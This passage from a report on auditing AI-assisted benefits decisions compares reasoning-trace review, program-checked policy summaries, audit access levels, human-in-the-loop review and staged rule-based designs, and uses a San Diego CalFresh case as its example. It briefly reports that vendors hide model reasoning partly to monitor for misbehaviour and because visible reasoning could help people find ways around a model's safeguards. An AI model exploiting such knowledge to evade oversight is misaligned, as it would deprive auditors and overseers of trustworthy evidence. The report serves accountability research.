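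In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark changed nothing, while the second exposed a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%, even though the two remarks look equally important.

In the main test, fewer than one step in 50 was consequential. The readers were language models, and the best one without special training achieved about a ninth of the highest score that random error in the measurements allowed. The researchers then trained models for the task. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked most important, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, which is close to the best measurable result, but only 8% to 16% were when the answer was right.

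This is somewhat encouraging for auditors, who mainly look for wrong decisions. But wrong answers often appeared suddenly at the very end of the reasoning, which made the decisive step easy to guess. Du and colleagues studied small models doing mathematics and did not test human readers. People may also find the task harder because models that reason at length can write more than 1,000 steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that long-winded text burdens both human readers and weaker models that check stronger ones.

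A step can also score zero on this measure when it is essential to the decision. Any competent model would add the San Diego man's two incomes anyway, so writing down the sum would hardly change the probability of "ineligible". An auditor would still have to check the sum, because the legal ground depends on it.

### A summary that a program has checked

Reviewers do much better with a different kind of evidence. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool called PolicySummarizer for people who review access policies, the rules that determine who may open which files in a company's cloud storage. These rules are hard to read because one statement can cancel part of another. The tool works in four steps:

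1. It converts the policy into an exact mathematical description of every request the policy allows.
2. It extracts a pattern that covers exactly the files people can reach. For a musician's policy with only two statements, this pattern was over 4,000 characters long.
3. A language model shortens the pattern. The musician's became a single line, which covers song files in one folder and lyrics in another.
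4. A program counts how many possible file names the long and short patterns share, up to a maximum length. If the overlap is below a threshold set by the user, the tool returns the long pattern instead.

The last step is necessary because the short pattern had practically nothing in common with the original for 27 of the 546 Amazon policies, although it matched exactly for 497.

Vatsa and colleagues asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to review policies, first from the raw code and then with the tool.

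| Task | Correct with raw code | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| List everything the policy allows | 25 of 41 | 41 of 41 |
| Give an example of unintended access | 29 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
| List what a change newly allows | 18 of 41 | 39 of 41 |
| List what a change no longer allows | 16 of 41 | 38 of 41 |

The researchers emphasise the rise from 39% to 93% in the last row. In both tasks about changes, the correct answer was "nothing", because the old and new policies were worded differently but had the same effect. Many people who read the code reported changes that didn't exist.

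The comparison favours the tool in two ways. Everyone used the raw code first, so they had already practised before using the tool. The researchers estimate that practice alone could have raised the 16 correct answers to about 28, still well short of the 38 with the tool. The tool also practically gave people the answers to the questions about changes. Since nobody reviewed policies from a prose explanation, the study doesn't directly show that an exact summary is better than prose.

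In a separate test, language models that reason before answering described policies fluently and consistently. But when asked whether a policy would allow a particular request, they were right only 59% to 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A reader therefore can't infer from a clear explanation that the model has understood the policy. PolicySummarizer uses a language model only to shorten a description that is already exact, and a program checks the result.

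An exact summary also lets the reader compare its claim with what she intended. Suppose a programmer who is updating the CalFresh income limits deletes the higher one by mistake. A note that he has "updated the income limits for the new year" would be true but would not reveal the mistake. A checked summary would list one-person households with incomes between $1,354 and $2,082 as newly ineligible, and anyone who knows the programme would object. The method works only for rules already written in exact form, which excludes judgments such as whether a benefit that "might end" counts as income.

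Cited sources can help for a similar reason. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Together, these studies favour evidence that a reader can test without trusting its author, such as a link to the payment report, an exact statement of what a rule does, or the best argument against the decision.

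How well this would work for benefits auditors is uncertain, because none of these experiments asked trained auditors to review benefits decisions with and without a model's reasoning. The radiologists and the high school graduates also judged the output of models that are now obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers will see fewer of them to learn from, and the remaining mistakes may come with more persuasive reasons.

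### What vendors show

An auditor can read a model's reasoning only if she has access to it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, according to Palod and colleagues. DeepSeek R1 shows the full text. A customer may also have no record of the reasoning if its software stores only the final answer. Regulators can sometimes get more. For example, the EU's AI Act will let authorities demand a high-risk system's documentation and, as a last resort, its source code.

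OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring when it first withheld the full text of its models' reasoning in 2024. Competitors could use the text to train their own models. OpenAI also wanted to leave the reasoning unpolished to watch for signs of misbehaviour, so the text might contain things unfit for customers. Anthropic has warned that people could study visible reasoning to find ways around a model's safeguards.

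These are reasonable grounds for not showing the text to everyone, but they are weaker grounds for withholding it from an auditor bound by confidentiality. An auditor with only a summary can't tell whether a missing factor was absent from the reasoning or the summariser left it out. She also can't cut the reasoning short or edit a step to see whether the answer changes.

The organisation that must explain a decision may not have the evidence either. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026, describes an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, software and human actions, often controlled by different companies. Businesses often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds applied afterwards. If San Diego County had bought such a service, its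 records might have contained only the man's file and the word "ineligible". The software company would have had the prompt, and the model's developer might have had the reasoning. The developer might have replaced the model by the hearing in September.

A county could require these records in its contract, or it could run a model itself. Colorado's labour department insisted, for privacy reasons, that claims data stay within its own systems, so Magesh and colleagues used models with downloadable weights. An agency that hosts its own model can also keep the full reasoning and stop anyone from changing the version without its knowledge.

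### Whether queries are enough

Many outside auditors can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, which researchers call black-box access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that this allows far less scrutiny than two other kinds of access. The table applies their distinction to a version of the San Diego case in which a model made the decision.

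| Access | What it adds | Use in the San Diego case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test inputs and their outputs | Lower the risk score in the man's file and see whether the answer changes |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity | Trace whether the risk score influenced the estimate of his working hours |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal tests and details of how the organisation uses the system | Discover that other software had chosen him for review |

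With white-box access, an auditor can also search more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, or retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The last row of the table matters most for the imagined scoring software. If that software only chose which households to review, and a separate program checked their incomes, an auditor could query the income checker however many times they liked and never learn that the scoring software existed.

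*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than sharing its internals. The article leaves open when auditors need more. The minimum is enough for some audits but not others. Paired tests for age discrimination need only queries, but investigating why the model treats older people differently requires more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers, and deep but secure access to information for the auditors.

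### Doubts about the human in the loop

Agencies often respond to concerns about automated decisions by having a person approve each decision, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to keep a human in the loop.

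The experiments support their doubts. If caseworkers follow wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered correctly alone, their approval is weak evidence that a decision is right. But the result depends on how the agency organises the review. A reviewer who records her own answer before she sees the model's can't just copy it. An agency could also mix some deliberately wrong outputs into the work, as the mammogram researchers did, and report how many its reviewers caught, which would give an auditor better evidence than a signature on every file.

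Outside assessors could examine the whole arrangement, including the reviewers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which assessors interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, collect data and code, and grade each stage of the system's development. A system gets the lowest overall grade if its owners give assessors too little access to evaluate it.

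The researchers tried the interviews on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They learned that the company had built its tool partly to show that it was doing something with AI, and that a user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people. But they did not collect the systems' data, documentation or performance figures, so the trials don't show whether the method would uncover wrong decisions. Six experts reviewed the method and mostly thought it was sound, but one could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" agreeing to it.

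## Combining the designs in one benefits decision

Each design described so far checks one thing well but leaves others unchecked, so some researchers want to split a decision into stages and check each stage with the method that suits it. Outside assessors could examine a benefits system more easily if its builders divided it into parts that can be tested separately.

In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 papers on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. They argue that current governance standards mostly confirm that an organisation has procedures for managing risk, and don't check its individual decisions. With explicit rules, an auditor can trace a decision to the rule behind it, and the agency can correct that rule without retraining a model.

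### The San Diego case in seven stages

Suppose San Diego County had used a staged system in June 2020. At intake, the software would record that the payment report of June 11 had opened the case. If a risk score had selected the man, the record would contain the score. The software would also compare the date of birth on the report with the one in his file, in case the report belonged to someone else with his name.

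A language model would then extract six facts: the household's size, whether anyone in it was elderly or disabled, the man's hourly wage, his expected weekly hours, and the amount and frequency of his unemployment payments. Age and disability matter because the ordinary gross income limit doesn't apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. The model would have to quote a source for each value, and a simple program would confirm that the quoted words appear in the document. This check would catch an invented quotation, but not a real passage that the model had misunderstood.

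The solver would apply the income rules but stop at any term the county had reserved for a person, such as "reasonably anticipated". The hearing decision that Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla reproduce defines this as income that the recipient and the county are reasonably certain the recipient will receive. If a recipient's pay varies but she agrees that she usually makes at least $200 a month, the county can count $200. A named caseworker would have had to decide how many of the man's 14 hours were reasonably certain. If the man could have counted on only two, his income would have been $2,054.32, just under the higher limit.

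| Stage | Check | Who or what performs it | Left on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Why the case came up, and whether the documents belong to this person | A program that matches names, birth dates and case numbers | The official reports are right and the file is complete |
| Fact extraction | Each value against a quoted source | A program finds the quotation, and a second extraction tests the value | The passage means what the model took it to mean |
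| Rule application | Whether the facts and rules entail the result | An SMT solver | The encoded rules match the law |
| Referral | Whether an open-textured term applies | A named caseworker, who gives a reason | Her judgment, and the list of terms to refer |
| Notice | Whether every figure and citation matches the record | A program with a fixed template | The claimant can understand it |
| Sealed record | Whether anyone has changed it | A hash held by the state's hearings division | The county recorded everything |
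| Appeal | Anything the claimant disputes | A hearing official, who can change a value and rerun the rules | People with wrong decisions appeal |

According to CalFresh Guide's *Continuing benefits while waiting for a fair hearing*, a household that appeals normally keeps the same benefit until the hearing decision. It can lose this protection if the office sends a new notice about another change and the household doesn't request a hearing on that notice within ten days. Software that sent a new notice after every data match could therefore cut off someone who had already appealed. The county could avoid this by having a caseworker review any new notice while an appeal is pending.

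### Three systems built in stages

Published systems cover parts of this design, mostly the middle stages. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks non-disclosure agreements against a company's negotiating policy. A language model turns each guideline into a logical rule, then writes a true-or-false question for each fact the rule needs. For example, one rule flags contracts that treat spoken information as confidential without requiring written confirmation. Its questions are whether the contract covers spoken information and whether it requires the confirmation. A language model answers each question from the relevant clauses and gives its evidence. An SMT solver then applies the rule, so the model never decides whether the contract complies.

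Malik and colleagues tested 95 guidelines on five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions whose answers the company's legal team verified. Only 64 of the 475 were violations. The counts in the table are approximations calculated from the precision and recall reported for each contract.

| Method | Violations caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything compliant | 0 | 0 | 86.5% |
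| GPT-4.1 reads the policy and the contract | 46 | 90 | 75.8% |
| PolicyGuard, also using GPT-4.1 | 54 | 20 | 93.4% |

PolicyGuard was also more consistent, with 97% of its decisions the same in all ten runs. But some of its accuracy gain came from clearer guidelines rather than the solver. PolicyGuard rewrites each guideline in more precise terms before translating it into logic. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 only the rewritten guidelines and the original policy, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly half of the total improvement. They did not test a version in which a language model answered the small questions and then combined the answers itself, so it is unclear how much of the rest came from the logic.

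The evaluation covers one company's policy, and the contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat it. PolicyGuard also answers the questions for each rule separately and doesn't check that the answers agree. A benefits system built this way could count two flatmates as one household under one rule and as two under another.

*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses ordinary Python code instead of logic. Code can count things, repeat a check for each item in a list, and skip questions that earlier answers make irrelevant. Small language models answer the narrow questions, fixed functions extract items such as the last message in a conversation, and the code combines the results. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program and then generates cases where the program might depart from the policy. A separate run of the same model labels each case from the full policy, and *SCOPE* uses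 the case only if the two labels agree.

| Task | Small model alone | Same model in SCOPE | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit an automated critic of fitness messages | 60% | 85% | 94% |
| Judge whether a support agent was right to involve a human | 56% | 82% | 89% |
| Check a research plan inside a long record | 59% | 87% | 89% |
| Match a request to items on a screen (overlap score) | 38% | 78% | 82% |

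The small model in the table is GPT-5.4 nano. Two open-weight models running the same programs came closer to GPT-5.5 than nano did, and beat GPT-5.5 on some tasks. In five runs of the screen task, these two models changed their answers in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Mazza and Levi estimate that running the programs on an inexpensive model costs 9 to 47 times less than using Gemini 3.1 Pro, another large reasoning model, not counting the cost of building the programs.

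Two errors that SCOPE found in its own draft programs would worry a benefits auditor. Under the customer-support policy, an agent should involve a human once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, unless new information has changed the situation. One draft question was easy to read but narrowed this exception to information that changes what the customer "fundamentally needs". One customer first reported that a blender was late, then learned that someone at his address had signed for it. The program counted this as a repetition, although the case had changed from a late parcel to a disputed delivery.

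The other error was in the code. An automated critic had rightly rejected a fitness message for having more than one sentence, but cited semicolons that weren't there. The program confirmed that the message broke the rule but never checked the evidence. A benefits program with the same error would approve a notice that ended a benefit for the right reason but cited the wrong payslip.

SCOPE finds such gaps by comparing its program with a strong model's reading of the policy, so it would not catch a misreading by that model. Its tasks had at most 286 test cases each, and none involved a legal decision.

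*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the information each step receives. When a language model works through a long task in one conversation, any earlier text may influence any later step. In NormCode, whoever writes a plan declares the inputs of each step, and the step receives only those inputs. The system numbers every step, such as 1.3.2, and stores its inputs and outputs. It also marks which steps call a language model and which only move data, and can print the plan in plain English for a reviewer who doesn't program.

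This would help an auditor of the San Diego case find out what caused the decision. If the step that estimated the man's hours never received his risk score, the score could not have influenced the estimate directly, whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. The score could still have had an indirect effect, for example if an earlier step had used it to choose which documents to pass on, but the auditor could look for that in the stored inputs without trusting the model's account of its reasoning.

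The evidence that NormCode works is thin. Guan and colleagues used it to add numbers of up to 150 digits, with perfect accuracy, and to run its own compiler, which turns instructions into plans. Python code did the final arithmetic in the addition test, so the result is little evidence of how well NormCode handles steps that need judgment. The researchers had not yet compared NormCode with other methods or tested it with lawyers or other experts. They also warn that their compiler "validates structure, not intent", so a perfectly traceable plan can still have the wrong goal.

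None of these three evaluations included an appeal or measured whether auditors found more errors. A staged design may not improve accuracy. *From Large Language Model Predicates to Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) describes a system that checks procurement offers with a language model and hand-written rules. The system performed about as well as the methods it was compared with, and its main advantage was that people could follow its decisions.

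### Six facts at 98%

A sound solver can't protect a decision from a wrong input. Suppose the model extracts each of the six San Diego facts correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that all six are right is

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

so about 11,400 of every 100,000 cases would contain at least one wrong fact, and the solver would reason flawlessly from it. Some errors would be harmless. If the model read the man's 14 hours as 12, his income would still be over both limits. If it read them as 1.4, his income would appear to be $2,023.11, and he would pass under the higher limit.

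The county could extract every fact with two different models and send any disagreement to a caseworker. Both models would be wrong about a given fact 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), and exactly one would be wrong 3.92% of the time. The table assumes the worst case, in which two wrong readings always match and so go unnoticed. It also assumes that settling a disagreement takes five minutes, the time that *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes for checking one possible error flagged by AI in a food-benefit case.

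| Method | All six facts right | Cases referred | Staff hours per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extraction | 88.6% | none | 0 |
| Two independent extractions, every disagreement settled correctly | 99.8% | 21.3% | 1,960 |
| Same, but caseworkers settle only 80% correctly | 95.2% | 21.3% | 1,960 |
| Two extractions that share half their errors, every disagreement settled correctly | 94.1% | 11.4% | 1,000 |

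Checking all six facts by hand at the same speed would take 50,000 hours, so double extraction would save a lot of labor even if it needs a full-time employee. The drawback for claimants is that about one household in five would have to wait for a caseworker.

The fourth row may be closer to reality than the second, since two models can easily misread the same smudged figure. A different kind of check would catch some of these shared errors. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) applies several layers of formal checks to a model's output. On a payslip, for example, the hours multiplied by the hourly wage should equal the gross pay. Errors may also cluster within a case, because a badly scanned file makes every fact harder to read. The share of error-free cases would then be higher than the 88.6% in the first row, up to 98%.

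Rereading the file can't reveal what isn't in it. Chohlas-Wood assumes that AI could never detect wages from a job the applicant hadn't mentioned.

### Errors between the stages

A system can also fail when every stage works as its builders intended. Suppose the extraction model correctly reports an unemployment payment of $900, but the solver's rules treat it as a monthly figure. The total would be $1,628.11 instead of $2,678.41, and the man would keep his benefit under the higher limit. An auditor who tested the model and the solver separately would find no fault in either. To find the error, she would have to follow whole cases from the original documents to the notice.

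Aircraft makers have audited the connections between components since the 1960s, but the practice is new in AI. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that looked beyond the model to how a system fits together. Nearly two-thirds only proposed an audit method, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Only about 10% assessed whether the connected parts were compatible, the check that would catch the $900 error. Even fewer examined whether it was clear who had authority over decisions.

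Davis and colleagues searched the literature in late 2024, so they missed later work. But one reason they give for the gap, that the parts often belong to different companies, probably still holds. Involving outside vendors in the audit came up in only a quarter of the documents. A county that bought its extraction model from one company and its rules engine from another would need both contracts to allow tests of the whole system.

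### Cost, change and decisions that resist splitting

An obvious objection is the amount of work involved. Someone has to encode the rules, write the extraction questions and maintain the connections between stages. Guan and colleagues admit that a 10-line program can become a 30-line plan in NormCode. Referral also adds staff time. If one case in ten needed a ten-minute judgment about uncertain income, 100,000 cases would take about 1,700 more hours.

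Pointing staff to a specific doubt may be much cheaper than asking them to search whole files. Chohlas-Wood used federal records of past errors to simulate reviews of food-benefit cases before payment. Reviews cost about seven times as much when cases were chosen by risk score alone as when reviewers also received AI flags for particular discrepancies. However, the AI was hypothetical, and Chohlas-Wood assumed that it would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags would be right.

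American states will soon have a financial reason to pay for such checks. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of its food benefits must pay at least 5% of the cost of those benefits. But federal reviewers calculate the error rate from a sample of households receiving benefits, which excludes households that the agency wrongly cut off. The penalty therefore gives states little reason to prevent that kind of mistake.

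Critics also worry that a system with so many fixed parts will break when the policy changes. Whether it does depends on the change. The yearly update of the CalFresh income limits requires replacing a few numbers. If the state excluded part of a person's unemployment benefit, the county would need a new rule and a new extraction question, and the payment reports might not show the excluded part separately. Malik and colleagues reply that experts can edit one rule or question in PolicyGuard without disturbing the others. SCOPE is less flexible because its questions and code are developed together, so a substantial change would probably require running the search again.

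A system that relies on a single model can change even when the policy doesn't. *Confidently Wrong* reports that GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no new version number. A later change could lower accuracy. A staged system still needs a model to extract facts, so that step can also change, but the rules stay the same. The agency can rerun the extraction on a fixed set of old files each month to check whether any values have changed.

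The hardest objection to answer is that some decisions can't be split into separate questions. A judge who decides where a child should live weighs many facts together, and the importance of each depends on the others. A long commute to school may matter little if the child is close to the parent who lives farther from it. Software could still extract dates and addresses, but the solver would have almost nothing to do. Dividing the rest into yes-or-no questions would change the decision, and a neat record of the answers would make it look more mechanical than it should be.

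Better models may also weaken the case for splitting a decision. SCOPE's average lead over the best single prompt was about 20 percentage points with the weakest model tested and only about three with the strongest. On the fitness task, the search with the strongest model selected just one question. If accuracy were the only aim, agencies might soon have little reason to split decisions, but an auditor would still have one because a single accurate answer doesn't show which fact or rule to dispute.

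The approach suits decisions that an agency makes in large numbers, under mostly definite rules, from documents that contain most of the facts. The agency must also be able to list the open-textured terms in advance and have time to refer them. Most CalFresh income decisions fit, as do many tax calculations and refund claims. Parts of immigration law may fit too. Aethis, the company behind *Confidently Wrong*, is running a UK pilot in which its software prepares eligibility assessments and solicitors make the decisions.

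The combined design does not suit choosing which households to investigate, because no rule defines the right choice. It is also a poor fit for emergency aid if a referral would leave someone without food for several days. For an office that makes only a few hundred decisions a year, a caseworker with a good checklist would probably be cheaper and just as easy to audit.
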